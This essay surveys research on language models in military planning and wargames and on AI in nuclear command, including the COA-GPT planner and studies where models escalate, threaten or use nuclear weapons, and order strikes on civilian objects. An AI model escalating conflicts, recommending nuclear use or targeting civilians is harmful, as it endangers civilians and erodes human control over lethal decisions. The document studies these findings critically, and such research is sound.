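A staff can ask a language model for the things officers write, such as summaries, plans and estimates of the enemy's intentions, whereas the vision programs in Maven produce a label and a score. By July 2023 the Pentagon was trying out language models in simulated conflicts.

### How an invented fact gets into a plan

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it much as they train Maven's vision networks, but on an enormous collection of writing, with the actual next word as the correct label. For most models, people then rate sample answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Orders, intelligence reports and extracts from doctrine go in as text,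 known as the prompt, and a map goes in as an image or a list of coordinates.

An officer might ask a language model for a plan to cross a river and give it the positions of the bridges, but not the weight each can carry. Such plans usually say which bridge the tanks will use and why, so the model may write, as a likely continuation, that the northern bridge can carry 70-tonne tanks. That claim reads exactly like one copied from an engineer's report, and the plan's timetable, fuel and artillery support may all depend on it.

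Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, add that models leave out information and cannot detect whether important context is missing. Developers can add software that searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. This helps if the engineer's report is in the collection, but otherwise the model may still make up the missing information.

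### COA-GPT, step by step

Armies call an outline plan a course of action, or COA. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an experimental planner that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory:

1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a commander. They include a few sentences of doctrine and list two permitted orders. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack one particular enemy unit.
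2. The commander supplies the mission, which in the test was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt also gives the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every unit. One version adds a map image.
3. The model, a version of GPT-4, writes a plan within seconds. It contains a name, a summary of the strategy and an order for each friendly unit.
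4. Software draws the plan as arrows on a map. The commander types corrections, and the model rewrites it.
5. Once the commander approves the plan, a simulator plays it out and counts the losses.

COA-GPT's instructions also require the model to explain why its plan is feasible and worth the resources it would use, but this explanation is generated text, like the plan itself. DART, the 1991 transport planner, calculated whether cargo would arrive on time, whereas COA-GPT tests a plan only in the last step, after the commander has approved it.

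Ordinary software can easily catch some errors. For example, the sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions gives an aviation unit an order that names an infantry unit as the attacker. A program could find this mistake by comparing identification numbers, but it could not find a weak bridge unless someone had supplied the bridge's strength.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the planner in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 50 simulated battles for each variant. Without human corrections, the text-only version outscored earlier AI methods on average. With corrections, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. However, the planner lost more friendly units than the other methods, probably because each unit got one order at the start while the expert and the other programs could react throughout. The score only partly reflects these losses, because destroying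 an enemy unit added ten points and losing a friendly one subtracted ten, so an even exchange left the score unchanged.

The enemy mostly waited in fixed positions. The corrections were also detailed, and the second called for splitting the force and named the bridge the scouts should take. The test shows that a model can turn a commander's idea into consistent orders very quickly, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model can come up with good ideas itself.

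### What armed forces have bought and used

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the Pentagon's language-model projects up to July 2025. They include Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI adapted for military planning, and Thunderforge, which Scale AI is developing with Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to draft operation plans and test them in automated war games, first for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

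A contract shows what the Pentagon wanted, which may differ from what staffs use. The clearest evidence from 2026 that staffs use language models is Claude's use inside Maven during the war with Iran. Accounts of it conflict, and they do not establish that a headquarters has fought a battle from a plan that a model wrote.

### The first crisis games, 2024

Advice about whether to fight is much harder to score than a plan for a river crossing, which a simulator can score. Researchers have therefore placed language models in invented crises and recorded the models' choices.

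Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran the best-known early war games. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All of them escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained with human ratings, escalated most. In one game it ordered a full nuclear attack and explained, "I just want to have peace in the world." These models are long obsolete, and the study now matters mainly because later researchers borrowed its design.

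It also lacked human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated whole teams. The researchers compared how often the experts and each model chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o.

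The study's results were mixed, although other researchers have summarised it as showing that the models were more aggressive than people. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon pick out targets. GPT-3.5 matched people's actions most often but was more willing than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels, so counting matching actions can mislead.

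The models were poor at representing disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, and a team of pacifists acted no differently from a team of aggressive sociopaths. A commander who used such a model to rehearse a staff argument would probably hear the same opinion from every simulated staff member.

### A nuclear crisis with a scoreboard

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities.

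Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic attack, meaning attack on the other side's homeland, in 76%. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. After one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its own level of force only a quarter of the time.

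The first figure may include games with extreme threats but no nuclear explosion, because Payne counts any choice at or above a certain point on the scale as nuclear use, and two of the choices above that point are threats to destroy the enemy. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is instead the share of games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as putting forces on alert.

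All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes in one case and a final warning in the other.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under deadlines. It crossed Payne's line for nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost every game without a deadline against another model, but won six of its eight deadline games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, however, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the briefing mentioned the nuclear taboo and then told the model to consider all options.

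The rules also rewarded force. On each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had acted more forcefully, and a side that gained enough territory won. A concession therefore usually lost territory, and near a deadline it could lose the game. The rules gave a leader no credit for avoiding a war by giving up territory.

The game's rules do not fully explain how the models behaved. In the same alliance-test scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The models differed, but each made only 14 appearances, so their exact percentages are not very reliable.

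### One model, three results

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler and much larger test. They asked eight models to recommend one action in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

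In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found almost the opposite. Nine models, again including GPT-5.2, advised a nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition, even when its side was already winning.

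| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Nuclear-armed rival, up to 40 turns | Crossed the line for nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, but time is running out | Crossed it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Defenceless rival, and a launch wins the game | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, five options, no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

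Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and another counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. The rest of the gap probably reflects what the researchers asked the models to do. Touchent's prompt described a game and said the leadership expected to win. He chose that framing partly because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. So none of these rates measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

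Small changes in wording could greatly affect whether a model launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate trial with an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often included moral concerns that were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched most of the time regardless of language, so translation is not a dependable safeguard.

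Framing had less effect in Jensen and colleagues' test. Sentences saying that the nation's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by at most 8 percentage points. The country made a bigger difference, with a share of 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland and found that all of them escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. Mistral Large 3 had the highest escalation score but told few lies, so software that looks only for false statements would miss this kind of escalation.

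### Unlawful targets

The crisis games mostly measure how far a model will escalate, but Drinkall also examined which targets it would choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed countries through 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, and Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. All three models ordered such strikes, with Llama averaging 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

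A test that stopped after one decision would not have shown this rise. But these were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, without the military instructions, lists of protected sites or lawyers that would accompany a real system. Drinkall presents the results as a demonstration of how to test a model before use, not as a prediction of how adapted military systems would behave.

### Making models escalate less

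Elbaum and Panter repeated the 2024 eight-country game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two remedies that a staff officer could apply without technical training. The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The second was to add a short instruction to the prompt.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
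| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Add 50 words on how conflicts escalate | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risks | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero. The original version averaged 0.08 per country, or about six across all ten games, so the drop is encouraging but based on few events.

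Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but if its most likely answer is to attack, it will recommend attacking more reliably. Jensen and colleagues found that a consistent model is not always a restrained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of their models in crises. It recommended no escalation more often than the other models did, but it also recommended nuclear use more often.

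The instruction to consider de-escalation is more promising, but the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. It is also uncertain whether the instruction would work on larger and newer models. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports testing prompts carefully, but a test of one small model in one game is weak evidence for that conclusion.

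### From a player to an adviser

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because of what strategists publish. The classic books are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while private doubts are less likely to reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, models that advise real staffs may also tend to escalate, because they were trained on the same books.

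War games also give human players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality, as War on the Rocks has noted. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same scoring, but Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all lacked such a group. The comparison with 214 experts is much better in this respect, but it used models that are now several generations old. Developers have also released newer models than those tested in 2026.

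These findings weaken the claim that a model would start a nuclear war if someone put it in charge, which nobody in these studies proposes to do. They do less to address the worry that a model's advice could sway planners. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, argue that if a first strike comes out best in six out of ten simulations, that number will influence how planners judge a real crisis. They overstate the evidence in saying that Payne proved AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the rates of under 2% that Jensen and colleagues found. But their argument about influence doesn't depend on that claim.

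An adviser can change a decision just by suggesting an option. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of ten. A staff that asks for ten separate plans has a 65% chance of seeing the threat at least once, compared with 10% for a staff that asks for one plan. If it appears, someone must explain to the leader why the threat is a bad idea, which shifts the discussion before any decision is made.

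The model's answer may also depend partly on chance. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers to an identical prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. A staff could easily discover this variation by asking the same question several times, but a leader who receives one well-written answer would not know that the next might have recommended a milder or more aggressive course.

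## AI in nuclear command and the commitments to human control, 2018–2026

In September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Yet specialists at a Washington workshop in February 2025 had broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the American system, mainly early warning and signal processing. Much of the contradiction comes from different uses of the term "AI". The workshop's summary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), includes "classic AI", meaning programs that follow hand-written rules, such as the expert systems of the 1980s. Shanahan was mainly concerned with newer systems that learn from data.

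### What software does in each function

The table gives the American position in late 2026, as far as it is public.

| Function | In use | In development or on trial | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Filtering of radar echoes and infrared signals | Learned software that separates missiles from other tracks | Comparison with recorded launches; detection of faulty sensors |
| Data fusion | Rule-based merging of data from several command centres | Software to link satellite, radar and intelligence data | Merging of allies' data |
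| Decision support | Programs that present options and consequences | Early exploration by Strategic Command | Simulation of an enemy's reactions during a crisis |
| Planning and targeting | Rapid retargeting of missiles | Nothing public | Drafting of war plans; estimates of which forces survived an attack |
| Communications | Programs that compose authenticated orders | AI for network security | Automatic rerouting around jamming or damage |
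| Maintenance | Nothing public | Nothing public | Prediction of which parts will fail |

Most of the new work is on missile warning and on combining intelligence from different sources. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

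Agahi also suggests that AI could spot faulty sensors, since technical failures have caused several false alarms. Checking the sensors would be useful, but it would not have caught the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors were working normally. To catch such errors, engineers would also need to monitor every link between the sensors and the screens.

The more sensitive uses are still proposals. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, is exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. But the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical points of nuclear decision-making, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). Participants in the 2025 workshop thought planning and decision support were riskier than maintenance or rule-based warning, because there is less real data to check the AI's answers against and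 people may have no time to check them.

Even automation that looks purely technical can affect who decides. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that command systems have long automated functions such as rapid retargeting, and that some of these caused no controversy. Hays gives a more troubling example. If software reroutes messages around a damaged link, the new route may bypass an officer who should have taken part in the decision, leaving that officer with authority they cannot use.

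*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear AI is for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although work on the security of nuclear networks continues. Much of the American equipment is also too old to run modern AI. Officials therefore have some time to decide where they want AI before contractors build it in.

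The danger is that a military could make AI part of nuclear warning without ever deciding to. Suppose the Air Force installs a program to sort satellite images for analysts. It works well, so a later version ranks the images by how likely they are to show launch preparations. A few years afterwards, someone adds the ranking to the display that senior officers use in a warning conference. Each step is small, but together they make a sorting tool part of the attack warning system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a later meeting of more than 60 specialists, calls this function creep. It recommends that any tool be reviewed, tested and authorised again before it moves to a more sensitive job.

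### No attacks to learn from

A warning system trained by machine learning needs labelled examples of both attacks and non-attacks. Armed forces have decades of recordings of non-attacks but none of a nuclear missile attack, because nobody has ever launched one. *AI nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers who study nuclear decisions also lack real examples, so they use data from simulated war games.

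Missile tests and space launches fill part of the gap by providing real recordings of burning rocket motors, from which a network can learn to tell a launch from a forest fire or sunlight on a cloud. But these rockets usually fly singly, from known sites, and not towards an enemy's cities, so the recordings are poor examples of an attack. Agahi points out that whether a launch is a threat also depends on the political and military situation, which the sensor data do not contain.

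Programmers can simulate attacks of any size. They can send 1,000 missiles along different paths, add noise, blind two satellites and check whether the software still keeps up. This properly tests the software's capacity and its geometric calculations. But programmers can include only the tactics, decoys and breakdowns they have thought of, which was Parnas's objection to missile-defence software in 1985. They also have to guess how sensors and communication links would behave among nuclear explosions.

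Mixing simulated and real data creates a further problem. If all the attacks in the training set are simulated and all the peaceful periods are real, a network can score well simply by learning to tell simulated data from real data. Simulated tracks may be slightly too smooth, for instance. Such a network might miss a real attack, because the data would look real, and confidently report an exercise as a real attack. It might have rated the simulated attack of November 1979 as more likely to be real than the officers did. Engineers can reduce the problem by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings, but without data from a real attack they cannot check that they have eliminated it.

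The shortage also limits what testing can prove. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of recordings without one, because a system with exactly that error rate would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a false alarm. They have those recordings, which amount to three and a half years. For one false alarm in 10 million hours, they would need 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. For missed attacks, if the system detects all of 300 simulated raids, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of raids like those. More computing cannot establish the rate for real raids.

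Learned software is therefore much easier to trust with the question "Is this a rocket?" than with "Are we under attack?"

### Whether better warning would buy time

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays quotes his assurance that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

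There is a serious case for this. Officers already depend on computers for warning, so it makes sense to improve them. Software that discards false tracks leaves officers with fewer alarms to assess, and software that merges reports in seconds leaves more of the missile's flight time for thinking. In the time budget for a Soviet land-based missile, the president had about five minutes. Cutting the assessment and conference from six minutes to two would raise that to about nine. Some participants in the 2025 workshop also thought that AI could offset human biases by presenting a more balanced set of facts. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, and they also supported a commitment to human control.

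The objection is that officials may not use the extra four minutes to think. Other workshop participants expected quick analysis to encourage quick decisions, and Cotton himself used the word "accelerate". A panellist at the 2026 meeting added that slow responses are valuable in themselves because they give diplomats and leaders time to reach one another before either side does something irreversible.

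Governments can also gain time without AI. A president who has ruled out launching before enemy warheads land gains more time than any software could provide, but might lose the land-based missiles. The workshop therefore recommended comparing each proposal for AI with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler equipment. It found no American guidance or agreed measures for doing so. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that AI saves time is plausible for particular tasks, such as sorting tracks, but unproven for the president's decision as a whole.

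### How accurate advice could still mislead

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin think that even advisory AI could contribute to a nuclear war. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes leaders who receive more information than they can absorb, at a speed that encourages escalation. In their account, the software could contribute to a war this way without launching anything, recommending a strike or making a mistake.

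In one of their hypothetical cases, a program correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official wonders whether they are preparing to fire. One can extend the example so that the official orders bombers to disperse, the other side's software correctly detects the bombers, and its officers start to worry too. Both reports are accurate, so a more accurate program would not have prevented this exchange.

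In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and Lin support their view of human judgement with older research on decision-making and a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American deaths. The strike was preferred to continuing the war by 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and by 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for a strike rose to 40%. About 35% chose the smaller strike, perhaps because it looked moderate next to the larger one.

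In this experiment, changing the list of options was enough to change the answer, even though nobody received false information. A program that produces lists of options for a president could influence the president's decision in the same way, whether or not its designers intended it to. In slides for a 2025 conference, *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin had already asked whether a president would still be "in the loop" if every screen in the room ran on GPT.

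The survey is better evidence about people than about AI. The respondents were members of the public, no software took part, and a staff officer could have arranged the options in the same way. The comparison also made people much less willing to kill 2 million, so a designer could use it to encourage restraint. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) goes further than Slovic and Lin and argues that decision support may systematically push leaders towards aggression. Crisis simulations with language models provide some support for this, but most of them had no human leader whose decision the advice could have changed.

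AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war in the near future. Slovic and Lin could agree, because in their account people start the war.

### Machines that retaliate

In 2019 the deterrence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", an automated system that would answer a nuclear attack. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president no time to respond, so an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership first. Automatic retaliation would remove that hope, and with it the main reason for a surprise attack on Washington.

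The argument for an automatic trigger is strongest for a country with few other ways to guarantee retaliation. The United States has submarines that are very hard to find and aircraft that can relay launch orders, and a president could also authorise senior officers in advance to retaliate. An automatic trigger adds something only if an attack kills or isolates everyone who could order or relay a launch but leaves both the weapons and the machine intact. Meanwhile, the machine could launch by mistake at any time while it is on. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 each day, it would be about 6% over a 60-day crisis.

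Russia's Perimeter, like the American proposal, was meant to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a more aggressive use in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helps Estonia. The threat is hard to believe because NATO could destroy Russia in retaliation, so a Russian leader would be reluctant to carry it out. It becomes easier to believe if a computer will carry it out regardless of the leader's reluctance.

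In an example with invented numbers, Britain would abandon Estonia only if it put the chance of a nuclear attack above 2%. It puts the chance that a Russian leader would order one at 1%, so it intervenes. If Russia convinces Britain that a computer will decide instead, Britain may raise its estimate to 20% and stay out, in which case Russia has gained by giving up the ability to change its mind.

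Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public, using the Estonian scenario. Respondents found the nuclear threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. Because the study included real politicians, it is better evidence than most surveys of the public. But respondents learned about the automation from the researchers and had no reason to doubt it. A real Russian government would have to prove that the computer was running and would recognise an intervention. It would also have to prove that nobody had kept a secret off switch, which is very hard to do with software.

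The machine would also need a definition of intervention. Seismic sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, but no sensor can detect NATO "coming to Estonia's aid". If the trigger were a large number of NATO aircraft near the border, an exercise might set it off, and NATO could avoid it by sending help by sea. A vague trigger would make accidents more likely, but the other side could act just outside a precise one.

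*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the paper behind the article, lists other objections. Hackers could interfere with the system. In another case like Petrov's, the officer might trust the machine. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, before people could work out what was happening. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated launch incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it, but they warn that it might work well enough as a threat to tempt someone to adopt it.

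### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, and the most important are below.

| Date | Who | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Which tasks political control covers |
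| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement" in actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Which actions are critical |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything that happens before the decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | The information behind the decision |
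| November 2025 | China | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Whether a person must act before each launch |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Warning, analysis and advice |
| 2026 | Russia | human judgement plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | What makes a role decisive |
| May 2026 | United States | a human "in the loop" and "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions | What the person in the loop must be able to do |

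The biggest difference between the commitments is the word "informing", which extends the three Western governments' promise of human involvement beyond the decision itself to the warning and analysis that lead up to it. The American agreement with China covers only the decision. Under that agreement, a state could let software detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a reply, as long as a leader authorised the launch. A leader might even claim that switching on an automatic retaliation system in advance was the human decision.

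The Western statement also has a weakness in that it never mentions AI, as Shanahan notes. He adds that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but that the published version left it out.

Congress included its wording in the defence authorisation act for 2025 as a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. Hays lists the validation of messages from command authorities among these safeguards, along with the human actions in the table. Such a statement gives officials a reason to reject a proposal, but it does not set a minimum review time or define a test that a system could fail.

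China's agreement in 2024 was a real change, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The American official Paul Dean had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*). Russia has preferred to make its own statements. In its comments on a UN resolution about military AI, it accepted human control as an important constraint, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. This objection is partly fair, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds that governments have not made clear what they mean by such terms, though it treats this as a reason to define them.

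Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" and has urged the other nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, however, calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, on military AI, in December 2024. A year later it adopted another, specifically on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which several nuclear-armed states voted against. Neither resolution is binding. The 2024 "Blueprint for Action", from a summit on military AI in South Korea, repeats the Western wording on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed it.

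During 2026 criticism of these promises became more specific. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports on a July meeting in Rome where Nobel laureates warned that people were losing control over nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. It proposes a binding agreement and technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block any software action that could lead to nuclear escalation. In November the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued for security agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. War on the Rocks had already given the practical reason, which is that an error can spread unnoticed through connected systems even if a person remains in the loop.

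### How to test human control

A government that wants to know whether its officers really control a system can test several conditions:

| Condition | Test at home | What a rival could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Put false data into one source and see whether another exposes it | Little, apart from shared notices of launches |
| Time to decide | Measure the minutes left for the decision in each exercise | Partly, from how quickly forces could launch |
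| A way to refuse | Leave the approval console unattended and check that nothing launches | Almost nothing |
| Usable logs | Reconstruct an exercise from the records alone | Whether someone later altered a file |
| Outside review | Give independent reviewers full access | That a review took place, but not its secret findings |

Whether people are in the loop or only on it depends on what the system does when nobody responds. If it proceeds after 60 seconds without a response, people have only a veto, however the manual describes their role.

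Refusal also has to be a practical option for the officers. Exercise planners can insert wrong warnings among correct ones and count how many of each the officers accept. Officers who accept every warning have no effective control, but the system is useless if they reject them all. Specialists at the 2026 meeting also wanted to test people and software together, because a model can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Even if officers catch all 20 planted errors in one exercise, they might still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run. They are also likely to look harder for tricks when they know it is an exercise. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

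Logs should record which version of the software was running, what each person saw and when, and where each claim came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If the log included this disclosure, an officer could see that a confidently worded paragraph came from a language model and ask for the original report, if there was time to read it.

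The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that people made the important judgements, and that engineers could test a component adequately before installing it. AI weakens all these assumptions. A review of a language model may be out of date when the supplier releases a new version, whereas a review of a launch key remains valid for years. Reviewers would also have to examine the intelligence and targeting systems that feed nuclear command. They need to understand both AI and nuclear operations, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI developers generally don't understand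 nuclear operations and that nuclear operators often don't understand the models.

### What rivals can check

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on warheads, which inspectors can count because they are large, rare and hard to copy. A government could show inspectors one program and install another the next day, and it would not want to show them the real one because they might find a way to attack it. It could instead give them a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program. If the government later had to produce the program, the fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the file, but not that the file had ever run the warning system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that limits on AI will be difficult to verify and recommends that states also limit themselves.

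The conditions for human control are easier to check than the control itself. If a country stores warheads apart from its missiles, its leaders have hours to examine a warning, and inspectors or satellites could see at least some signs of a change. Rivals can also announce missile tests in advance, try out their emergency communications together, and publish the rules requiring a person to approve a launch. These measures reduce the harm the software could do in a few minutes, though they don't reveal what it does. The expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has made even familiar inspections harder to arrange.

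An unverified promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is worth more than an unverified promise to limit warheads. A state can gain an advantage by hiding warheads, but it usually gains nothing by secretly letting a computer launch them, since a secret machine can't deter anyone and an accidental war would destroy the state too. The greater danger may be that rivals wrongly believe a state has such a machine, as participants in the 2025 workshop feared, and shorten their own procedures in response. Governments could make that mistake less likely by explaining their procedures to one another. As of July 2026, however, the major nuclear-armed states were holding no active discussions on how to put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.
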